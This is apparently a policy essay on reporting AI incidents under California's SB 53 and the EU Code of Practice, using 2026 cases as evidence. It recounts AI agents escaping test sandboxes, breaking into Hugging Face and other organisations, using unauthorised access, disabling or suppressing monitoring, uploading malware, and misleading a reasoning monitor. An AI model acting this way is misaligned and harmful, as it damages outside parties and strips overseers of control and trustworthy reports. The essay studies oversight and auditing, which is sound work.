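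Even if a wider duty lowers completeness, the authority may learn more from it. Take an invented year with 3 harmful incidents and 300 escapes that did no harm. Under a harm trigger with 90% completeness, the authority expects about 3 reports. Now extend the duty to the harmless escapes and suppose that firms report only 30% of them:

(0.9 × 3) + (0.3 × 300) ≈ 93 reports

Completeness has fallen from 90% to 31%, but the authority has 93 cases to study instead of 3. Someone who looked only at completeness would conclude that the reform had failed.

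The argument against requiring more reports is that they add work and can make important cases harder to find. American device makers filed about 2.9 million malfunction reports in just over three years, or roughly 211 for every report of a death. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has decades more experience than any AI authority, changed its rules in 2000 to cut reports of events with little safety significance.

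The number of officials needed to review reports depends heavily on how the reporting duty works. The monitor described earlier catches 100 real incidents in 10 million runs and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If firms forwarded every alert and an official spent half an hour on each, reviewing them would take about 5,050 hours, or three full-time staff, which a state could afford. But a billion runs would require about 300 people, and the chairs of the Code's drafting group wanted the AI Office's whole safety unit to grow to 100.

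So forwarding every alert won't work for long, and developers would have to screen them first. I don't find that burden a strong objection for companies of their size, which ought to be reading these alerts anyway. SB 53's findings include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but the computing threshold already excludes most of them.

A more serious objection is that a behaviour trigger can put careful firms at a disadvantage. A firm that watches its agents closely will find and have to report more escapes, while a careless firm can truthfully report none. This is less of a problem with a harm trigger, because a victim may complain whether or not the developer was watching. Lawmakers who want reports of dangerous behaviour probably have to require monitoring too.

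Most of the argument about burden is against reporting every event separately and quickly. A law could require a full report within days for severe harm and for a short list of unmistakable escapes, and only a periodic count for lesser near misses. Under the Code, developers already commit to providing individual or aggregate data on near misses, but only where these seem connected to a serious incident they are reporting. A developer with 200 near misses and no serious incident would not have to provide any of this data under that commitment.

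### Proposals to widen the duty

After the July attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In an August 2026 post that Engadget quotes, the company proposed monitoring models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

This definition would cover the invented agent whatever the files contained, as long as they were confidential. It doesn't require an injury or a judgement about catastrophe. But the quoted request is for monitoring and doesn't expressly include a duty to report what the monitoring finds. If the legislature adopted it without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, developers would notice more escapes but might not report any more of them to the state.

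OpenAI's definition also excludes incidents confined to the developer's own systems, such as an agent switching off its monitoring and collecting passwords inside the company's network. It would leave out deployed models too, because it covers only training and evaluation. A legal duty on the developer to report matters most for the internal incidents, which usually have no outside witness.

In a September executive order, Governor Newsom told two state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, as CalMatters reports. The recommendations, which he released on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and a power for the state to order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Lengths News. The reporting duty stays as it is until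 the state changes the law. Newsom had earlier raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

The hard part will be deciding what the "range" includes. An agent that edits a file after someone told it not to has acted outside its limits, and this may happen many times a day. If every such case counts, the authority will drown in them. If only attacks on outsiders count, it will miss the internal escapes. If the state names specific recorded events, as the nuclear rules do, the list might include:

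- an agent connecting from a test environment to a machine that the developer doesn't control
- an agent using a password or key that nobody gave it
- an agent disabling or altering the software that monitors it.

The list would need exceptions for tests that invite the behaviour. An agent might also find a dangerous route that isn't on the list, so lawmakers could keep a general clause, like the one about deception, to cover such cases.

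Under SB 53, from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who must report. This review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it won't settle what developers must report.

If California widens the duty, the number of reports will jump for reasons unrelated to safety. Cal OES could record whether each new report would also have qualified under the old definition, so that it has one series it can compare before and after the change.

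A federal law could also change what the states receive. CalMatters considers federal regulation unlikely under President Trump, but all three state laws let a developer comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York requires developers that do this to send its office a copy of each report at the same time. California and Illinois can accept a federal rule that doesn't require copies for the state, so they could stop receiving reports when developers start reporting to the federal government.

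## What frontier developers reported in 2026, and what came out later

The public learned of most known AI incidents in 2026 from victims, outside researchers and company blog posts. Reports to authorities under the new laws played almost no visible part. The dates are incomplete, but for several incidents they show whether the delay came before or after the developer noticed.

### How the incidents came to light

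OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack but quick to announce it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the attacking agents took between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and it told the public the next day. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that the threat was long over and the FBI already knew by the time OpenAI noticed. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed the attack, in which case OpenAI might not have noticed it either.

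OpenAI seems to have known about the German wiki incident before it became public. From 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DSEwiki, a site for software developers, as a notice board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If so, better monitoring would not have made the incident public sooner, because OpenAI's leadership already knew.

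In a third case, OpenAI and the people who found the incident disagree about what happened. On 11 September, independent security researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. An authority would need the logs from both sides to decide whether the agents attempted a cyberattack or did something that perhaps leaves little to report.

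Other developers also disclosed incidents late. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

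In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED warned that the other developers might also have something to disclose. By mid-September, it had come out that Meta and Moonshot AI did.

OpenAI disclosed other incidents itself. KQED reports that in July, the day before it announced the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. In late September it said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI found this in a review of its models' past behaviour, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Such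 reviews can find incidents that monitoring missed, but only long after they happened.

The shortest known delay before disclosure followed an escape that monitoring detected. On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI had published an account by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

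The table sets out the dates. A dash means that the accounts named in this section give no date.

| What the system did | When | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection | OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office; date undisclosed | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
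| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a notice board | 11 May–2 July | Weeks before the story broke, according to Reuters | — | No report from OpenAI to the AI Office as of 18 September | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents used, and allegedly tried to attack, RubyGems | May | — | — | No formal report to the AI Office as of 18 September | 11 September, from outside researchers |
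| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites | June | — | — | — | Autumn at the latest; Florida's and California's lawsuits mention it |
| An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub | — | — | — | — | 20 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents interacted unexpectedly with US government websites | — | During a review of past behaviour | — | — | Late September, from OpenAI |
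| An OpenAI agent escaped a training run and reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | — | — | By 25 September, from OpenAI |

The Australian case may be the most sensitive because one of the sites held health information, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

The column for affected parties is nearly empty. OpenAI says it notified affected organisations, but this general statement doesn't show whether they heard in time to protect themselves. A reporting form could include a field for the date of notification.

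Incidents that affected outsiders are also more likely to appear in the record. The Hugging Face, wiki and RubyGems incidents all left traces on computers outside OpenAI, where other people could find them. California also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Outside researchers would have had little chance of discovering such access.

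### Whether OpenAI told the EU about the wiki

Two news reports appear to contradict each other on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. After the wiki story broke, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission was fully aware of "the incident" and had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color printed his remarks in an article about the wiki, so readers would naturally conclude that he meant the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

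Both accounts can be true. In his quoted remarks, Regnier didn't say which incident the report concerned, and he declined to say when it had arrived. OpenAI had filed a report about Hugging Face, so he was probably referring to that one. Euractiv's account is the better guide because it is later and names each incident, but OpenAI could still have reported the wiki incident after 18 September.

If Euractiv is right, publicity alone did not lead OpenAI to report an incident. The wiki incident had been public for two weeks and the RubyGems incident for one. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly, since the one incident it reported seems to be the most serious. That fits the evidence, but so do other explanations, because there are only three incidents. For example, OpenAI may still have been investigating the RubyGems incident.

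None of this establishes that OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv presents the missing RubyGems report as a failure to comply with EU rules, but also says the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that there was no formal report. The Next Web points out that the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

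The Commission also had little time to establish what it expected. It could not enforce these duties until 2 August, after all three incidents had ended. By 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color. If the Commission asked about incidents, the answers could reveal some that nobody reported.

### Reports under California's law

No developer is publicly known to have reported an incident under SB 53. As KQED points out, the law requires developers to tell Cal OES, not the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers have reported no incidents or have reported some confidentially.

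KQED concluded in July that the law did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. It reasoned that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause a catastrophe, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But KQED overlooked the clause on models that deceive their developer. That clause has an exemption, but it probably doesn't extend to a test of hacking.

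The conclusion may still be right. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says the agent tried to hide its actions, but doesn't say whether it tried to hide them from OpenAI or Hugging Face. Even if the agent deceived OpenAI, the company would have had to report the attack only if the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

A stronger candidate appeared in October. California's complaint says OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press story *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If the agents did this in ordinary use rather than in a test designed to elicit it, their behaviour was close to what the deception clause describes. OpenAI would then have had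 to decide whether the risk was high enough for the clause to apply.

OpenAI has a written procedure for such decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a section on critical safety incidents, with separate parts on detecting them, investigating them and reporting them to outside bodies. Cal OES could check whether the procedure works by asking OpenAI which incidents it considered under the procedure and why it decided not to report them.

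### The 27 published incidents and the 80 on OpenAI's own count

California had to investigate to find out how many incidents OpenAI knew about. The state announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had by then publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators about more than 80. The higher figure is OpenAI's own count of times it lost control of agents during testing, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has tested the allegations.

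If both figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about at most a third of the cases it knew of:

27 / 80 ≈ 34%

The 34% ratio of published to known incidents doesn't measure how far OpenAI complied with its legal duty to report. The 27 published incidents are public disclosures, not filings with an authority, and most of the 80 known incidents may not have been reportable. If the law required OpenAI to report only 4 of the 80, for example, the ratio would be 34% whether it had filed all 4 confidentially, and so complied fully, or filed none.

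According to IBTimes UK, the lawsuit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it broke California's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. Neither claim depends on a duty to report incidents to Cal OES, since a company can mislead the public about incidents it didn't have to report.

The ratio also excludes losses of control that OpenAI never noticed. If OpenAI knew of only half, there were about 160, and the public heard of about 17% of them. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office says the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The total is uncertain without those answers, but their absence is not evidence that it is large.

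The ratio also depends on what counts as one incident. In September, OpenAI published a report about a model that inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of its own task summaries. The number of published incidents is also 27, apparently by coincidence. If the state counted that report as one incident, counting each summary separately would change the share OpenAI disclosed from 27 of 80 to 53 of 106, or half.

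Florida, which has also sued OpenAI, alleges that the number of hacks by OpenAI's agents had risen to "several dozen" by 25 September. According to The National Law Review, it also alleges that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their products bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or did something similar. If 10,000 of those cases were OpenAI's, 27 published incidents would be about 0.3% of them. The counts differ so much because hacks, losses of control and bypassed guardrails are different things.

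Still, by California's figures, a public database that included every incident OpenAI had disclosed would lack about two thirds of the incidents the company knew about. Without a description of each case, outsiders can't tell whether the missing incidents were minor or whether OpenAI was more reluctant to publish the worst ones.

California says it doesn't have those descriptions. According to the complaint, which The Vanguard USA quotes from the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". To use the count of 80, the state would need to know when each incident happened, when OpenAI discovered it, and whether an outsider found it first. It could then check how many of the incidents outsiders found were already on OpenAI's list, which would be some evidence of how much OpenAI notices by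 itself.

OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since the Hugging Face attack the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. According to CBS News, he also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

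The reply is a reasonable objection to treating OpenAI as uniquely careless. A company that reviews its old records will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and no comparable count exists for OpenAI's competitors. But the reply, as quoted, doesn't explain why more than 50 known incidents remained unpublished. Bonta's office could find out whether OpenAI is unusual by asking the other developers the same questions.

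### What OpenAI's voluntary framework promises

On 16 September, two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing incidents, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of concerning behaviour. "Misalignment" here means behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. This is far broader than the legal definitions of a reportable incident and includes hiding a mistake from a user.

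OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to EdexLive's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. It had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or had put them in the documents that accompany new models. It now intends to publish cases before it has fully explained or fixed them. It also promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reports.

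Any employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to disclose it. They put each case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
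| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, which may require notifying third parties or a broader safety review | None |

The framework's biggest weakness is that it sets deadlines for simple cases but none for the third track, where OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have belonged, according to The Korea Times. That leaves the kind of incident that prompted the framework without a deadline. OpenAI could announce within days that an incident had occurred and publish the details later, since investigating an attack on another company takes longer than explaining an altered summary, and the victim may want time to repair its systems. In July, it announced the attack one day after linking it to its own agents.

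The deadlines could make a large difference for simpler cases. OpenAI discovered at least three of the six cases on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published them 114 days later. If the framework's target of twelve business days runs from discovery, OpenAI would have had to publish by about 10 June to meet it, about three months earlier than it did.

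It would not have helped OpenAI discover the cases sooner. In one of the three, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express dates this to October 2025, about seven months before OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI discovered all three cases on the same date, which suggests that it found them by searching old records and not through alarms at the time.

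According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, each report is supposed to cover what happened, what harm it did and how OpenAI discovered it. Those details would help other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models. OpenAI also wants to work with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators to develop more objective criteria for disclosure. It says it is working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government. For now, its own technical staff decide what to publish, and the framework is voluntary.

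OpenAI correctly warned that the six reports describe individual instances and "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". OpenAI found 27 altered summaries in one case, but to calculate a rate we would need to know how many summaries it checked. If it publishes more reports next year, that could mean only that its employees flagged more cases.

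## Making sure incidents are noticed and reports are checked

A firm can report only the incidents it notices. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic found out in August. Until then, it could not have reported the incident under any law. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that finding such incidents can be expensive. An authority therefore has to check the reports firms send and also make sure that firms look for incidents.

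### What a developer can see

A developer can see the most during its own tests and training, where it controls the computers and can record everything an agent does. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can record their requests and the model's answers but may not see the consequences. For example, if an agent's command deletes the wrong files on a customer's machine, the developer may have a record of the command but not of the damage.

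A developer sees less of how its model is used when another company builds the model into a product, because that company deals with the users. It sees least with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can record | Who else might notice an incident |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests and training | Every action, if it keeps the logs | The owner of an outside system that the agent reaches |
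| Tests run by an outside partner | Depends on the contract and on who runs the test environment | The partner |
| Customers' use through the developer's servers | Requests and answers, but often not their effects | The customer |
| Another company's product | Depends on what that company passes on | That company and its users |
| An open-weight model on someone else's computer | Usually nothing | The user or the victim |

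The people in the last column may not notice an incident either. In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had broken into three organisations. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had detected the break-in.

A duty that falls only on developers will therefore bring in few reports about open-weight models. If the developer of such a model reports no incidents, the authority learns almost nothing about how safely people use the model. To find out, the authority would have to collect reports from the companies that run the model and from victims.

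### What firms have promised to watch for

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to tracking serious incidents throughout a model's life and to monitoring models after release. The Code's suggested methods for finding incidents include reading police reports, news, social media and research papers, and telling customers and users how to report problems. These are sensible ways to learn of harm done by a released model, but they would do little to reveal an agent collecting passwords inside the developer's own network. The developer has to find that kind of activity in its own logs.

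OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework summarises its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident from sources including automated monitoring, employees, users' support tickets, regulators and the press. Staff then decide whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the appropriate teams. A response team investigates the cause and the extent of the harm. OpenAI also assesses whether any law requires it to report the incident.

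The plan covers more kinds of incident than the law does, which should make reporting more complete because an engineer can pass on a strange episode without first deciding whether it shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI promises to meet legal deadlines, but the published summary sets no time limit for passing a case from one internal step to the next, so a case could wait for weeks before anyone considers whether the law covers it.

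A company with an incident procedure can still miss incidents if it doesn't monitor the activities where they occur. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In the July incidents, neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew that the test machines had a live internet connection.

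Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a human. It has also asked outside organisations to continuously monitor the unreleased models they test with reduced safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour seen in these incidents.

Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public registry of Python packages. Because of the model's reasoning, the monitor classified the whole environment as simulated and found no real harm. Monitors need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as a record of which outside addresses it contacted.

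### Anthropic's search of its old records

Anthropic found its incidents through a *look-back review*, a search of stored records for incidents that nobody noticed when they happened. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted the review, which began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account on 30 July.

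Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms the figures repeated in news reports. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six runs, or about one in 23,500, led to unauthorised access. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

The review missed one incident. Anthropic said in an update on 9 September that it had used an AI agent to search its records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included the January break-in, which brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The missed transcripts were apparently not among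 the 141,006 runs, so even a perfect reading of those runs would not have found the fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe or worse.

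This is stronger evidence than the first review, but it still isn't a complete count. Milder incidents may exist, and the first scan could have missed an agent that misbehaved without leaving signs of internet access. Anthropic's own model also did the second reading. An outside reviewer could repeat the search using a different model and looking for other signs, such as altered monitoring software.

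### What a random audit would have found

An authority might hope to avoid such a large search by checking a random sample. Suppose it had drawn 10,000 of the 141,006 runs, and its reviewers would have recognised any of the six problem runs. The chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − 10,000 / 141,006)⁶ ≈ 36%

The authority would probably have found nothing. It would have had to check about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one problem run.

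Even the larger sample would probably have missed at least one of the three incidents. It would have had an 86% chance of including at least one of the four runs that hit the same organisation, but only a 39% chance of including each of the other two runs, so the chance of finding all three incidents was about 13%. To be 95% sure of finding an incident that occurred in only one run, reviewers have to read 95% of the runs. If reviewers recognised only half of the problem runs they read, the chance of finding any incident by reading 10,000 runs would fall from 36% to 19%.

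Searching suspicious runs first is far more efficient than sampling at random. Anthropic's first scan left only 1.9% of the 481 million transcripts for closer review. But random sampling is also a poor way to check the transcripts that such a scan doesn't flag. If an auditor read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no incidents, there could still be up to about 140,000 problem transcripts among the rest, at 95% confidence (by the rule of three).

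The auditor could learn more by planting staged incidents in the logs. If the scan flagged 85 of 100 staged escapes, it probably catches most escapes of that kind. Real escapes may be harder to spot, particularly if agents misbehave in ways the auditor didn't think of.

Random audits work much better on the later steps of the reporting chain, where the firm has already narrowed down the cases. If 5% of the alerts that staff dismiss were dismissed wrongly, an auditor who checks 60 dismissed alerts at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Anthropic, for example, found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments, which left those environments in use longer than they should have been.

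### Checks on the reports themselves

The easiest way to check reports is to collect them on a structured form, so that a computer can compare one filing with another. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this with the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database in which industrial plants report the chemicals they release. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, the agency looks for plants that report a large change, repeat the same quantities on several parts of the form for more than two years, or give significantly different figures to other EPA programmes. An AI authority could look for a developer whose agent runs tripled while its reported near misses stayed at exactly 12, if the form includes both numbers.

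Follow-up questions can reveal information that the form leaves out, as California says they did when it asked OpenAI about its losses of control. Authorities should also ask how the firm discovered each incident, because a firm that learns of most incidents from outsiders is probably missing others.

A *nil return* is a signed statement that no reportable incident occurred in a period. The toxics inventory has a similar requirement. GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities* explains that, for each chemical they use above certain thresholds, plants must submit either a detailed form or a simpler one certifying that they don't need to file the detailed form. If an AI law required nil returns, an empty portal would be less ambiguous, because a firm that had forgotten to report would stand out. Someone senior would also have to ask staff about incidents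 before signing.

But a firm can honestly file a nil return that is wrong. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have signed a statement that it knew of no break-ins by its models, although there had been some in January and April. A useful nil return would therefore describe how the firm searched for incidents, including how many runs took place, what share it monitored and how far back it looked.

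Developers also have to keep their logs long enough to review them later. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have had no record of the January break-in when it looked in August. The Code of Practice commits signatories to keeping the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. This may not cover the raw logs of runs that seemed uneventful, which a look-back review needs. A law could set a minimum period for those logs too. It should also require firms to store them where agents can't alter them, since California alleges that OpenAI's agents could disable monitoring.

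Auditors need a complete list of runs to sample from, or they will miss incidents such as the one in January. They could check the developer's list against its records of computing time, because the developer would need to explain any large block of time with no matching transcripts.

Audits should also be compulsory. EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports* are based on site surveys that are voluntary and confidential. Confidentiality may encourage plants to be frank, but plants with the worst records can decline to take part.

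### Comparing reports with outside evidence

An authority can also compare reports with evidence that the firm doesn't control. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the toxics inventory with the concentrations measured at EPA's pollution monitors. Plants reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar falls.

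They also examined the first digits of the figures. In many kinds of natural data, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. For lead and nitric acid, the plants' figures didn't follow the pattern the researchers expected from the monitors' readings. They concluded that the plants' estimates for these two chemicals were probably inaccurate. Plants may have guessed or rounded, so this doesn't prove dishonesty. Frontier developers will file too few reports for a test of digits, but comparing their reports with outside records could work.

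Such records already exist for some AI incidents. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded in an attack, and Anthropic learned only later that its model was responsible. An authority could ask registries and cloud companies about attacks that came from developers' addresses, then check whether the developers had reported them. Outside researchers can also supply leads. For example, The Next Web reported that researchers claim OpenAI's agents used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

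De Marchi and Hamilton show that a check can expose bad data. The evidence that checking improves later reports is weaker. Disease reporting is more complete where health departments actively look for cases, but those departments may also put more effort into reporting generally. Brehm and Hamilton (1996) describe a Minnesota enforcement programme that found many companies had not reported their toxic releases. Most were small polluters, so including them barely changed the totals. An AI authority can't assume that the incidents it is missing are also minor.

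Anthropic's fourth incident is an encouraging example. The company found the overlooked transcripts while preparing for METR's investigation, so the prospect of an outside check improved its records before METR examined them. This is only one case, and Anthropic had agreed to the investigation voluntarily.

### Who can check AI developers now

The European Commission sent AI developers its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right for the first requests, because Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

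The Commission sent the requests in two sets, according to Mondaq. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other concerned safety and security, and the Commission has not named its recipients. Nemko Digital adds that the Commission wanted evidence of how companies prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

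The answers should help the Commission judge how well developers can notice incidents, although those topics do not include a list of past incidents. Mätzler reports that providers of the most capable models also received questions about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting. By 24 November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents specifically, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

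The Commission can evaluate a model itself if the information it receives is insufficient. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose. Tests of a model's capabilities can't show what it did in the past, so the Commission needs logs and internal case files to find missing incidents. It can demand documents to verify compliance with Article 55, presumably including incident records.

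The Commission can inspect premises and interview people in some cases. According to Mondaq, these powers apply to AI *systems* under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, such as those built by the company that made the underlying model. For the models themselves, Mondaq describes only information requests and evaluations. An unreleased model under test may not count as a system, so inspectors could lack access where outsiders are least likely to notice an incident.

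The Commission also collects information that it can compare with developers' reports. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and a channel for companies that build on others' models. These companies may see incidents that the original developer can't.

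American states rely more on outside auditors. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. An auditor could confirm that a firm has an incident procedure and follows it, but still not discover what the procedure misses. Audits would improve incident data only if auditors had access to raw logs and dismissed alerts and were required to tell the authority about unreported incidents.

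In September, Anthropic pledged to host outside evaluators within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. This is the closest the AI industry has come to having on-site inspectors like those at American nuclear plants, but the evaluators' access depends on what the developers agree to.

Earlier reviews show how much those agreements can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

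Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the details would harm Anthropic commercially and help other developers move faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is a reasonable basis for keeping research secrets from the public, but a weak one for withholding incident records from an authority that can keep them confidential.

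METR's agreement to investigate the four break-ins is more promising. It gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. A resident evaluator would need similar access permanently. A law could let developers redact what evaluators publish but guarantee that the authority sees the full version. A developer then could not use a confidentiality agreement to keep an unreported incident from the state.

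## Setting penalties for silence, lateness and false reports

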